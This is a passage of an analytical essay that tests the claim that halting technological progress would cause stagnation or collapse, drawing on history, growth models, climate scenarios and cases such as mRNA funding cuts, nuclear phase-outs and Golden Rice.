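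Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, gives Suleyman more support. Interviewed in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he says that an economy without growth eventually becomes "a zero-sum game", in which people can improve their lives only at someone else's expense. That would explain how stagnation might lead to conflict. But much of his book concerns what causes stagnation. New ideas do best where inventors can turn to many independent backers, whereas spreading a proven idea takes large organisations and capable officials. Societies that fail to adjust the balance between the two stop advancing, often because people who profit from the old methods obstruct the new ones, as Europe's craft guilds did for centuries in the cities they controlled.

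If Frey is right, stagnation and collapse can have a common cause. A ruling group strong enough to keep out new machines can probably also keep its tax exemptions and ignore complaints, either of which might bring down the state. Invention and the state would then fail together, even if the lack of invention did little damage. The Soviet Union is the best modern example for Suleyman's argument, since its growth slowed before it broke up. But central planning harmed much else besides invention. Frey notes that a Soviet aircraft engineer with a new idea could ask for money from the Red Army, then perhaps two or three other bodies, and if they all refused, the idea went no further. The same system also had to feed people while the country competed with a richer superpower.

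Trouble can also cause stagnation, as when a kingdom losing a war stops paying its engineers. A historian looking back over a thousand years may think the decline in new inventions and the fall of the government happened at the same time. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, notes that social conflict was common before some Chinese dynasties fell, but that the order of events alone doesn't show that the conflict caused the fall.

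Roman adds that most single-cause explanations of collapse are cherry-picked. Rome had fought off barbarian attacks for centuries before the ones that supposedly destroyed it, and the Minoans had survived earlier earthquakes. The same objection could apply to explanations that blame stagnation. To test them fairly, a historian would have to count the stagnant societies that survived and the inventive ones that fell, as well as the stagnant ones that fell. Frey's own examples don't consistently link stagnation to collapse. Victorian Britain survived the loss of its technological lead, while the Mongols conquered Song China even though it was one of the most inventive societies of its age.

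The archaeologist Guy Middleton doubts that many of the famous collapses belong in one category. Tainter compares the western Roman Empire with the Classic Maya and the Ancestral Puebloans of the American south-west. The first was an empire, the second a group of competing states with a shared culture, and the third a single smaller culture. Political systems fell in all three, but Middleton argues that the civilisations changed and survived. The Maya "collapse" took about two centuries. The Norse in Greenland seem to have left in an orderly way, without the final fight over the last cattle that some writers have imagined.

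Middleton also thinks that accounts of collapse are "reflections of our own times and concerns". Writers worried about the climate attribute collapse to drought, and a technology executive, unsurprisingly, attributes it to a shortage of technology. The warning applies equally to Kemp, whose 2025 book is about inequality and predatory elites.

### Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns suggests that a society can turn away from new technology without soon collapsing. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, after more than a century of civil wars, and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. Between 1633 and 1639 his grandson Iemitsu issued edicts that kept out nearly all foreigners and forbade ordinary Japanese to leave, though Chinese and Dutch merchants could still trade at Nagasaki. Japanese armies had used firearms in large numbers during the civil wars, and the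 shogunate restricted their manufacture and ownership but never eliminated them.

More than two centuries of internal peace followed. The state survived famines and peasant revolts, and both the cities and the economy grew. Between 1640 and 1850, the lack of foreign ideas did not cause the country to collapse.

Japan did not stop innovating entirely, however. Farmers and craftsmen kept improving their methods, and some scholars learned Dutch to read European books on medicine. The shoguns mainly restricted foreign contact and one kind of weapon. Suleyman could fairly reply that the country stayed stable because it kept innovating. Even so, Japan is evidence that a society can hold back a good deal of technology for a very long time without collapsing, which is relevant to narrower restraints on AI.

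In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with warships, some of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's shogunate had no fleet that could resist him. In March 1854 it signed a treaty under threat of force, opening Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships, and within fourteen years its Japanese opponents had overthrown it. Perry had made its weakness obvious, but it had also long been short of money, and samurai from powerful domains had grievances of their own.

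The Tokugawa state would appear in a table of lifespans as ending after about 265 years, somewhat below Kemp's average, but it did not collapse by Tainter's definition. The government that replaced it was more centralised and soon ran a modern army and a national school system, so complexity rose. Japan lost a regime and, through the unequal treaties of the 1850s, some control over its own affairs.

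Japan was in danger because its technology had fallen behind that of other countries. If nobody else had developed steamships and better guns after 1639, Perry could not have forced the ports open as he did. But Japan could close this gap. In December 1854 the Satsuma domain in the far south commissioned a Western-style warship with ten guns, and Japanese officials and students were soon travelling abroad to learn about other foreign technology.

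Frey describes the same kind of pressure in Prussia and Russia. Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 led Prussia to abolish its guilds, and Russia began to liberalise after losing the Crimean War. Defeat by a stronger rival showed both governments the danger of being backward, and they reformed to avoid losing again.

### If the whole world stopped

A worldwide halt would keep countries from falling behind others as Japan did, as long as every country complied. States could still invade one another with the weapons they already had, but stagnation would put none of them at a special disadvantage. A country that cheated could eventually coerce the others as Perry coerced Japan, so this protection depends on enforcement.

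Internal dangers would remain even if every country stopped innovating. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a computer simulation of farming states in the Old World, in which 30 per cent ended in internal crises, caused partly by a shortage of elite positions for those who wanted them. Growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, all fell to internal crises. A simulation of ancient farming states is weak evidence about modern societies, but it suggests that a state can fail without an outside threat. The rising costs Tainter describes would be another internal danger.

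A global halt would remove the pressure to reform and the supply of tested foreign inventions that helped Japan recover. Frey says that competition between states and, more rarely, public pressure have been the main ways of overcoming entrenched interests. A worldwide agreement would weaken that competition. Frey also worries that established companies could capture rules meant to slow technology and keep them in place for a long time. He doesn't favour every invention, and wishes that nobody had developed the cotton gin. After 1854 the Japanese could buy a steam engine from abroad or hire someone who knew how to build one. If the whole world stopped and later regretted it, people would have to do the missing research themselves.

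Societies that stopped developing new technology could still change in other ways. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told the University of Exeter that some past societies survived crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves". Reinvention can mean a new tax system or constitution, neither of which requires new technology. A ban on technology would leave people free to attempt such reforms, unless the authority enforcing the ban came to see the reforms as a threat.

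The historical premise is therefore much weaker than Suleyman makes it sound. History gives good reason to fear falling behind an armed rival, and some reason to think that a society with rising costs and no new source of energy will eventually be in trouble. It does not show that stagnation alone usually causes collapse, and it includes no case in which the whole world stopped innovating. Even the pessimistic reading gives little cause for alarm about a ten-year halt, since the costs Tainter describes build up over generations and Japan went more than two hundred years before its restrictions did it serious harm.

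## Living standards without new technology

A country can grow poorer for generations without collapsing, so the weak historical case doesn't settle Suleyman and Bhaskar's premise that living standards depend on continued innovation. Since the 1950s, economists have had a simple model of what happens if invention stops everywhere but people go on producing, trading, saving and teaching their children what they already know. In this model, average income stops rising but doesn't fall.

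### The Solow model

Robert Solow, an American economist, published the model in 1956. Workers use capital, meaning machines, buildings and roads, to make goods. They consume most of the output and invest the rest in new capital. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. A driver, for example, gains a lot from a first lorry but hardly anything from a second. Yet a fixed percentage of all capital wears out each year, so as a country builds up its capital, replacements take a growing share of investment and eventually all of it.

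Suppose output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker. Each year, people invest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out. A country with 1 unit of capital per worker produces 1 unit of output, invests 0.2 and loses only 0.05, so it grows. Once it has 8 units, it produces 2, invests 0.4 and loses 0.4, so it stops growing. A country that started with 27 units would produce 3, invest 0.6 and lose 1.35, so it would shrink until it too had 8.

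If people invested 40 per cent of output instead of 20, output per worker would rise to about 2.8 and then stop again. Schooling has a similar limit, because people can't keep adding years of education for ever. Only better methods keep output per worker growing indefinitely. Solow estimated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

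Suleyman and Bhaskar are therefore right that lasting growth depends on invention. But without invention, the country in the example still produces 2 units per worker every year, as long as people replace what wears out. Income per person falls only if something else pushes it down. Suleyman and Bhaskar name ageing, scarce materials and climate change, and economists who study population add a shortage of people to come up with ideas.

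### Fewer workers to support everyone else

If ageing reduces the number of people working in a country from 50 in every 100 to 42 over fifty years, and each worker produces as much as before, output per person falls by 16 per cent. To cancel the loss, output per worker would have to rise by 19 per cent in total, or about 0.35 per cent a year. That is only about a third of the rate that would triple productivity in a century, but even such slow growth is hard to sustain without invention.

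The population would age with or without a halt to technology, but a halt would remove the easiest way of paying for it. If each non-worker receives half of what a worker keeps after tax, the tax needed to fund this rises from 33 per cent of a worker's output at the start to 41 per cent at the end. Workers and pensioners would both be about 11 per cent worse off.

A shrinking workforce also has an advantage, because the remaining workers have more machines and buildings each. Discussing earlier growth models in *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) explains that capital per worker would keep rising forever if the population fell faster than capital wore out. In practice populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent a year or less, while capital wears out at 3 to 5 per cent or more, so capital per worker settles at a constant level.

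In the Solow example, a workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year eventually has 12 per cent more output per worker than a stable one, enough to offset more than half of the loss from ageing. But if retired people drew down their savings, as Suleyman and Bhaskar expect, and investment fell from 20 to 16 per cent of output, this gain would be cancelled exactly, and income per person would fall by the full 16 per cent.

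Governments have other remedies that don't require new technology. If 3 more people in every 100 stayed in work, the loss of income would be 10 per cent instead of 16. Ageing would also eventually stop lowering income if birth rates and lifespans stabilised, even at levels that make the population shrink, because the proportions of old and young would then stabilise too. The fall would take several decades. In a country where income had been growing by 1.1 per cent a year, a 16 per cent loss would return income to its level about sixteen years before the halt.

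### Running out of resources

Hamilton and Hartwick (2014) recall in *Wealth and sustainability* that economists in 1974 were still asking whether running out of oil and other natural resources must lead to economic decline. Solow showed that people could keep consumption constant despite a finite resource, provided that capital could replace the resource well enough. John Hartwick then found the saving rule behind this result, which is to invest as much in produced capital each year as the resource used up that year was worth. A country that uses up $10 billion worth of oil would invest $10 billion in capital such as factories and railways, leaving its descendants a different kind of wealth.

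The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace a resource. When it equals 1, each halving of resource use reduces output by the same percentage, however little of the resource people already use. If a halving reduces output by 3.4 per cent and 12 per cent more capital makes up the loss, the next halving requires another 12 per cent, and people can continue indefinitely. When the elasticity is below 1, each halving reduces output by a larger percentage than the last, and eventually no amount of capital can make up the loss.

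*Sustainable development, the Hartwick rule and optimal growth* (Hamilton, 1995) examines how consumption depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource. If the elasticity is below 1, consumption declines. If it is exactly 1, people can keep consumption constant, and if it is above 1, consumption could rise. Solow's result at 1 also requires capital to contribute more to production than the resource does, which is a reasonable assumption for most modern economies.

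Solow's result also relied on capital that never wears out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) found that steady decay of capital makes constant consumption much harder to sustain. Replacing worn-out machines takes production every year, and production uses some of the resource. If people build more machines to use less of the resource, they have more machines to replace, and a finite stock can't supply those replacements forever. Inventors could avoid this problem by finding methods that need less and less of the resource, but a standstill would stop them from looking.

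Suleyman and Bhaskar's premise is strong for any resource that is finite, essential and impossible to reuse or replace, but such a resource is hard to name. Oil is finite, but people already know how to get energy from sunlight and wind. The lithium, cobalt and graphite that worry Suleyman and Bhaskar go mostly into batteries. Recyclers can recover much of the metal from old batteries, and a sharp rise in demand may cause years of high prices without exhausting the supply.

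Manufacturers can also make sodium-ion batteries, which need far less of these minerals. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, now considers nearly all the battery types that its climate plans call for to be sufficiently developed, including sodium-ion. In 2023 companies were only just announcing the first commercial sodium-ion batteries. A halt in 2015 might therefore have caused a shortage of battery minerals that a halt today would not.

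### Climate change and the missing quarter

The IEA also publishes the best-known estimate of how much the world's climate plans rely on technology that isn't ready. Its Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario describes one way for the energy sector to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by that date. The agency sorts the emission cuts by the maturity of the technology behind each one. In the 2021 version, technologies not yet on the market delivered nearly half of the cuts needed in 2050. *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) reports that the share fell to about 35 per cent in the 2023 version and to about a quarter in the 2025 version.

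Most of the latest fall came from real progress, especially in batteries and in ships that run on ammonia or methanol. The rest came from changes to the scenario, in which the IEA's analysts now expect less from some unproven technologies. In the 2025 version, they assume about a fifth more renewable electricity capacity than before, a third less hydrogen in 2050, and a fifth less capture of the carbon dioxide released by industrial processes such as cement-making.

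Energy use released 38 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, so the remaining quarter is nine or ten gigatonnes a year. Countries would go on emitting roughly that amount if they used everything already on the market but developed nothing new. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated in 2021 that every thousand gigatonnes adds about 0.45 °C of warming. At that rate, these emissions would warm the world by a little over 0.4 °C a century for as long as the halt lasted.

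A halt would also make it harder to undo past warming. The IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* calls passing 1.5 °C inevitable. In its scenario, warming peaks at about 1.65 °C around 2050 and falls back below 1.5 °C by 2100, but only with technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which are expensive and unproven at scale. The estimate of a quarter also understates the effect of a halt, because the scenario assumes that technologies already on sale will keep getting cheaper and better.

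Still, three-quarters of the emissions cuts depend on things that people can already buy or do, and countries are far from making them. For the next couple of decades, slow adoption would probably do more damage to the climate than a lack of inventions. After that, the missing technologies would matter more and more, because without them the world could make the last quarter of the cuts only by producing less of whatever causes those emissions.

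A halt confined to AI would slow some of this work without stopping it. Participants at an IEA forum in Toronto in October 2025 expected AI to transform the search for new batteries, fuel cells and corrosion-resistant materials. They said this would depend heavily on good data and quick ways to test candidates in real conditions.

### When there are fewer people to have ideas

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that even without any bans, a shrinking population could gradually bring the world to a technological standstill. Women in high-income countries were having about 1.7 children each on average, and a population needs slightly more than two per woman to replace itself.

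In the simplest version of Jones's model, people have ideas in the course of their ordinary work, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, it halves about every 69 years, and so does the growth rate of knowledge. Growth never quite stops, but it fades so quickly that all future growth adds up to a finite amount:

final income per person = present income per person × e^(g/η)

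Here g is today's growth rate of income, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and e is about 2.72. If both rates are 1 per cent, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times its present value. Jones also considers a version in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Using estimates of how quickly that happens, he finds that income levels off at only 60 to 90 per cent above today's level.

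In this outcome, which Jones calls the Empty Planet, living standards stop improving while the population shrinks towards zero. In a longer version of the model, where parents choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to encourage larger families can't escape this outcome even if it then adopts the best possible policy. If it acts early enough, population and income both keep growing, which Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos.

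Jones's figures also suggest that, in a world with a shrinking population, income per person would eventually reach between 1.6 and 2.7 times its present level without a ban on invention, but would stay at its present level under a complete ban. Later generations would therefore have between about 37 and 63 per cent less under the ban than without it. That is a huge loss, but they would still be as rich as people are now.

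Income does not fall in Jones's main model, which leaves out the loss of knowledge because modern societies may be good enough at storing what they know. He notes that living standards would decline if knowledge decayed at a constant rate while the population shrank. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's earlier discussion of Tasmania, where the stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, and of nearby Flinders Island, whose small population died out. Kremer doubted that such losses mattered much for the world as a whole.

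A ban on new technology could also erode existing skills, because much technical knowledge is held in people's habits and not in books. If engineers design no new jet engines for sixty years, there may be nobody left who has designed one. Repairing and rebuilding old models would preserve some of the skill, but it is unclear how much, and economists' models of growth are little help in estimating it.

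In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso expect the world's population to peak within a few decades and then fall quickly. Most people already live in countries with fewer than two births for every two adults. Spears and Geruso argue that as the population falls, the progress of the last two centuries would probably slow "or even reverse". They reject the idea that the people who remain would be better off because each would have more of the planet.

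The argument that growth in living standards would slow is much the same as in Jones's model. The argument that living standards would fall requires something more, such as fixed costs. A railway line costs about as much to maintain for five million people as for ten million, and a drug for a rare disease costs as much to test when half as many patients need it. As populations shrank, each person would have to pay more for such things or go without.

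Both works give Suleyman and Bhaskar some support, since a world with fewer people needs each person to be more inventive. Jones mentions AI as one possible solution, because it might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising even as the population falls. In other work he weighs that benefit against the risk of extinction. But he presents the Empty Planet as a possibility to take seriously, not as a forecast, and even in that scenario every later generation is richer than the present one.

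### Growth from technology that already exists

Most people don't yet live with the best technology available, so their incomes could rise for a long time after invention stopped. Economists call this catch-up growth. South Korea was poor in 1960 and rich by the end of the century, mainly because its companies learned to use and then improve methods developed elsewhere. A country with an eighth of the richest country's income would take about 43 years to catch up if its income grew by 5 per cent a year and the richest country's didn't grow.

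If everyone reached the current income level of rich countries using those countries' current methods, world output per person would rise two- to threefold, about as much as the rise in productivity that Suleyman and Bhaskar call for. Average world income is a little over a third of the average in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures adjusted for price differences.

Adoption can also be quick. Pakistan's government exempted solar panels from import duties and sales taxes after the price of imported gas rose sharply. According to the IEA, the country's total solar capacity probably overtook that of its conventional power stations in 2025. Almost a fifth of the more than 600 energy technologies the agency tracks are on sale but not yet widely used.

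Catch-up growth is only a partial answer to Suleyman. Many poor countries have had access to modern technology for decades without catching up, because they lacked capable governments, reliable electricity or investors willing to take the risk. Growth in Nigeria would also help pay for German pensions only through trade and migration. And if billions of people reached today's rich-country incomes with today's methods, they would use far more energy and materials, worsening resource depletion and climate change. Still, because poor countries can grow by adopting existing technology, a halt would hit rich countries first, and the average person in the world could keep getting richer for a generation or two.

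Steady-state economists question whether rich countries need to grow. Herman Daly, the best known of them, argued in *Steady-State Economics* (1977) for keeping the population and the stock of physical goods constant, at a level sufficient for a good life, while using as little energy and material as possible to maintain them. John Stuart Mill had welcomed a "stationary state" in 1848. He thought people who no longer had to struggle to get ahead might have more time for what he called the art of living.

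If Daly and Mill are right, a rich society could accept the flat income of the Solow model without much regret. But neither of them defended a technological standstill. Mill expected industry to keep improving and hoped people would use the gains to work less. Daly wanted better technology so that people could live well on fewer resources. Both opposed endless growth in the quantity of goods, but a ban on invention would also prevent the improvements in quality they hoped for. A steady state would also do little for people who don't yet have clean water, which is why Daly thought rich countries should stop growing first.

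### Collapse, slow decline or neither

The end of technical progress does not by itself cause collapse or decline. Income eventually becomes constant in both the Solow model and Jones's Empty Planet, and existing methods can probably meet the rising demand for battery minerals.

Ageing, the last quarter of emissions, fixed costs in a shrinking population and the gradual loss of skills are all reasons to expect slow decline, and their combined effect could be serious. Suppose ageing reduces income per person by 16 per cent over fifty years, and everything else reduces it by another 0.3 per cent a year. Income would then be 28 per cent lower after fifty years. If it had been growing by 1.1 per cent a year before the halt, that would be roughly its level thirty years before the halt. Rich countries did not collapse at that level of income, and a loss spread over half a century is too slow to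 count as a collapse by Tainter's definition.

Collapse is a real prospect only under harsher conditions. The world might run out of an essential resource that nothing can replace, or it might warm far more than the missing quarter would cause, perhaps because countries failed to use the technology they had. Suleyman and Bhaskar don't show that either is likely.

They could still argue that a slow decline would turn into a collapse for political reasons. Governments borrow and promise pensions in the expectation of growth. Suppose a government makes a fixed promise that it expects to cost 10 per cent of national income in fifty years, assuming that income grows by 1.1 per cent a year. If income falls by 28 per cent over that period instead, the same promise will cost 24 per cent. The government would have to break its word to pensioners and lenders or raise taxes on people who were already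 getting poorer. Some governments would fall as a result. Others would rewrite the promises early, while the gap was still small, and they would have several decades to do it.

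## Crisis response and the cost of blocking a technology

A government has decades to adjust when its pension promises slowly outgrow its income, but it may have only weeks to respond to a pandemic. COVID-19 is the obvious recent test of the premise that some crises call for new inventions. Several countries relied on a kind of vaccine against it that no regulator had previously approved.

### Thirty years of work and eleven months

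A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a fragment of a virus, which the immune system learns to attack. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961. In 1990 a team led from the University of Wisconsin injected it into the muscles of mice, which then made the protein it coded for, but mRNA broke down quickly and tended to cause inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found that changing one of its chemical building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. Other groups developed tiny droplets of fat that carry RNA into cells. By 2017 researchers studying MERS, a disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, had worked out how to hold the virus's surface protein, known as spike, in the shape that best trains the immune system.

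Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days and gave the vaccine to its first volunteer on 16 March. On 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared, Britain authorised the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time.

If governments had banned mRNA research in 1990, lifting the ban in January 2020 would hardly have helped. Scientists would still have had to work out how to keep mRNA from causing inflammation and how to get it into cells, all while the pandemic spread. The mRNA case is the best evidence for the premise because the useful research came long before anyone knew what it would be for.

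Without mRNA vaccines, the world would still have had other Covid vaccines. The Chinese companies Sinovac and Sinopharm grew the virus and killed it with chemicals, much as Jonas Salk had done with polio in the 1950s. China began giving these vaccines to some workers in the middle of 2020, before the large trials had finished. They were worse than the mRNA vaccines at preventing infection, but they prevented many severe cases. A ban on mRNA research would therefore have deprived the world of only the advantage the new vaccines had over the best available older ones.

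### How many lives the vaccines saved

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ almost eightfold. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. It used each country's deaths to estimate how fast the virus would have spread among people with no immunity, then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines. It estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020 based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

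John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and three colleagues reached a much lower figure in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, estimating that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They calculated this by age group rather than simulating an epidemic, multiplying the number of vaccinated people by the share likely to catch the virus, the share of infected people who die, and the share of those deaths that a vaccine prevents. *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate* (Riedmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025), which Ioannidis also worked on, used similar arithmetic to estimate how many Austrians had to receive a vaccine in 2024 to prevent one death.

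Only the simulation includes the infections that vaccinated people don't pass on, but this explains little of the gap. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their estimated 19.8 million lives saved to direct protection of vaccinated people. Most of the disagreement must come from how many people would have caught the virus and how deadly it would have been. Take a million vaccinated people over 70, and suppose the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths. If 20 per cent of them would have caught the virus and 2 per cent of those would have died without a vaccine, it saves 3,600 lives. If the shares are instead 60 and 4 per cent, it saves 21,600.

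The higher estimate probably overstates the deaths because it assumes that people without vaccines would have gone back to offices and restaurants just as they did in the real world, where many felt safe because they had been vaccinated. Watson and colleagues didn't adjust for this because they couldn't predict how governments and the public would have behaved. Many governments would have kept restrictions for longer, so the harm from having no vaccines would have been partly deaths and partly lost schooling and work. The lower estimate leaves out the infections that vaccinated people didn't pass on and the relief to crowded hospitals, and it relies on fatality rates that some epidemiologists consider too low.

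Even 1.4 million deaths for lack of a vaccine would be terrible. But 19.8 million is about a quarter of one per cent of the world's population, and countries survived the waves that came before the vaccines. COVID-19 supports the claim that a halt can do great harm in an emergency, though a halt would be catastrophic in Suleyman's sense only in a much worse emergency.

### The mRNA projects cancelled in 2025

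The United States has since given up some of this capacity. On 5 August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays for defences against pandemics and biological attacks (HHS, 2025). The decision covered 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports that they included work by Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch on a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports that the department had already revoked a contract with Moderna worth nearly $600 million for a bird flu vaccine in May.

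Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. justified the decision by saying that the vaccines don't protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Scientists interviewed for Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* called the officials' claims about safety and effectiveness factually wrong and expected the cuts to hurt related fields. The evidence on COVID-19 is against Kennedy, since both estimates of lives saved are in the millions, though they differ on how many.

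This was a withdrawal of public money, which is much narrower than a ban. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reports that some contracts in their final stages could continue, although the department would start no new mRNA projects. The department's other mRNA work was unaffected, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). Companies and other governments can also continue their own mRNA work.

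The decision may turn out to do no harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that it delays a good bird flu vaccine by three years, that the chance of a bird flu pandemic is 1 per cent a year, and that having the vaccine ready would save a million lives. The chance that nobody dies because of the delay is then 97 per cent, in which case Kennedy can say that the critics were wrong. The expected loss is still about 30,000 lives. A politician who saves $500 million this way gets the credit immediately and will probably never have to answer for any deaths.

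### Closing nuclear power stations

When a technology was withdrawn longer ago, economists can try to count the deaths that resulted. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, Japan stopped running its other nuclear stations and burned more fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used the price rise as a natural experiment. Because the rise came from a decision about nuclear safety and was larger in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, the study could separate its effects from those of the weather. People used less electricity where it cost more, and more of them died in very cold weather.

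In a brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compare the deaths from higher electricity prices with those from the Fukushima accident itself. They cite an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Higher electricity prices probably killed more people than that within four years, if the rest of Japan responded to prices as the places they studied did.

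The comparison assumes that without the shutdown the stations would have kept running safely and prices would have stayed low. Closing the other stations could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused, not with the deaths from Fukushima. The brief's total for Fukushima is a poor guide to future accidents because most of it came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The government might also have prevented many of the deaths from cold by helping people with their bills while the reactors stayed shut. The abstract of the final version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

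In response to Japan's nuclear accident, Germany closed almost half its reactors at once and set a date for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records from power stations to predict which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal-fired stations and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The study estimated the total cost at $12 billion a year, with deaths making up more than 70 per cent of it.

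That estimate depends heavily on the value economists choose for each death, here more than $7 million, and also on how many deaths a given amount of soot causes. In the journal version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a lower estimate with a wider range, €3 to €8 billion a year. They still conclude that the phase-out makes sense only to someone who greatly overestimates the danger of an accident. A defender of the policy could answer that closing the reactors helped build political support for wind and solar power. If Germany would have built less of either with its reactors running, the comparison makes the phase-out look worse than it was.

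Much of the harm in both countries came from what replaced the reactors. Kharecha and Sato (2019) found that Japan and Germany would have avoided many deaths from pollution if they had cut coal and gas by as much as they cut nuclear power. The phase-out also left Germany with fewer choices in an emergency, because it could not restart the reactors it had permanently shut. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the German government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months, until April 2023, and brought coal-fired stations back into service.

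### Golden Rice

The nuclear studies concern technology that countries already had. Golden Rice is a closer parallel to a halt, because farmers in India have never had it. Genetic engineers inserted two genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year worldwide, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

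*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost because Golden Rice did not arrive in 2002, when its developers had expected the first commercial varieties. It compares the government introducing the rice that year with introducing it in 2012. The benefit figures come from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study, in which the rice saves about 204,000 healthy years of life a year, or roughly 9 per cent of what India loses to vitamin A deficiency. On that basis, India lost about 2 million healthy years of life to the delay, or 1.4 million after discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future.

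They also asked how much harm officials must have feared for the delay to make sense. For this they used a real-option model, a way of valuing the chance to wait and learn before making a decision that is hard to undo. Valuing a healthy year of life at only $500, they put the benefit of introducing the rice at once at $2,764 million, minus whatever harm the officials feared. In the model, waiting takes ten years on average and has an even chance of showing that the fears were groundless, in which case the government then introduces the rice. With money discounted at about 3 per cent a year, waiting is worth

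0.5 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02955) × $2,764 million = $1,067 million

where 0.1 is the yearly chance that the answer arrives. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the feared harm exceeds the difference, about $1,697 million, or $199 million a year over the decade. Setting up the programme and maintaining the seed would have cost about $20 million in total.

The economists inferred the $199 million by assuming that Indian officials were weighing costs and benefits sensibly, then working out what the officials would have had to believe to act as they did. But the officials may simply have been slow, or worried about the next election.

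Critics objected more strongly to the starting date, since breeders had no variety ready for farmers in 2002. In their reply, *Golden Rice* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman blame regulation for that too. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, which pushed breeders to choose one and cross it slowly into local varieties, when they might have tried many at once. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the rice would have been ready in 2002 under lighter rules, and ordinary breeding problems probably caused some of the delay. The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

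The other complaint was that vitamin capsules and better diets could prevent vitamin A deficiency instead. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that cheap alternatives would make Golden Rice unnecessary, but point out that these have existed for years and the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Even a quarter of their estimated loss would be half a million healthy years of life.

### Forecasting hurricanes

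AI already helps people prepare for hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center traditionally relied on models that solve the equations of air flow and heat on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, was instead trained on nearly 20 terabytes of data on the world's atmosphere and records of almost 5,000 storms. According to results its developers published in *Nature* in August 2026, the model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes this as about ten years' progress at the previous rate.

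In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted a storm's position five days ahead up to 30 per cent better than the center's official forecasts, and its strength about equally well, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

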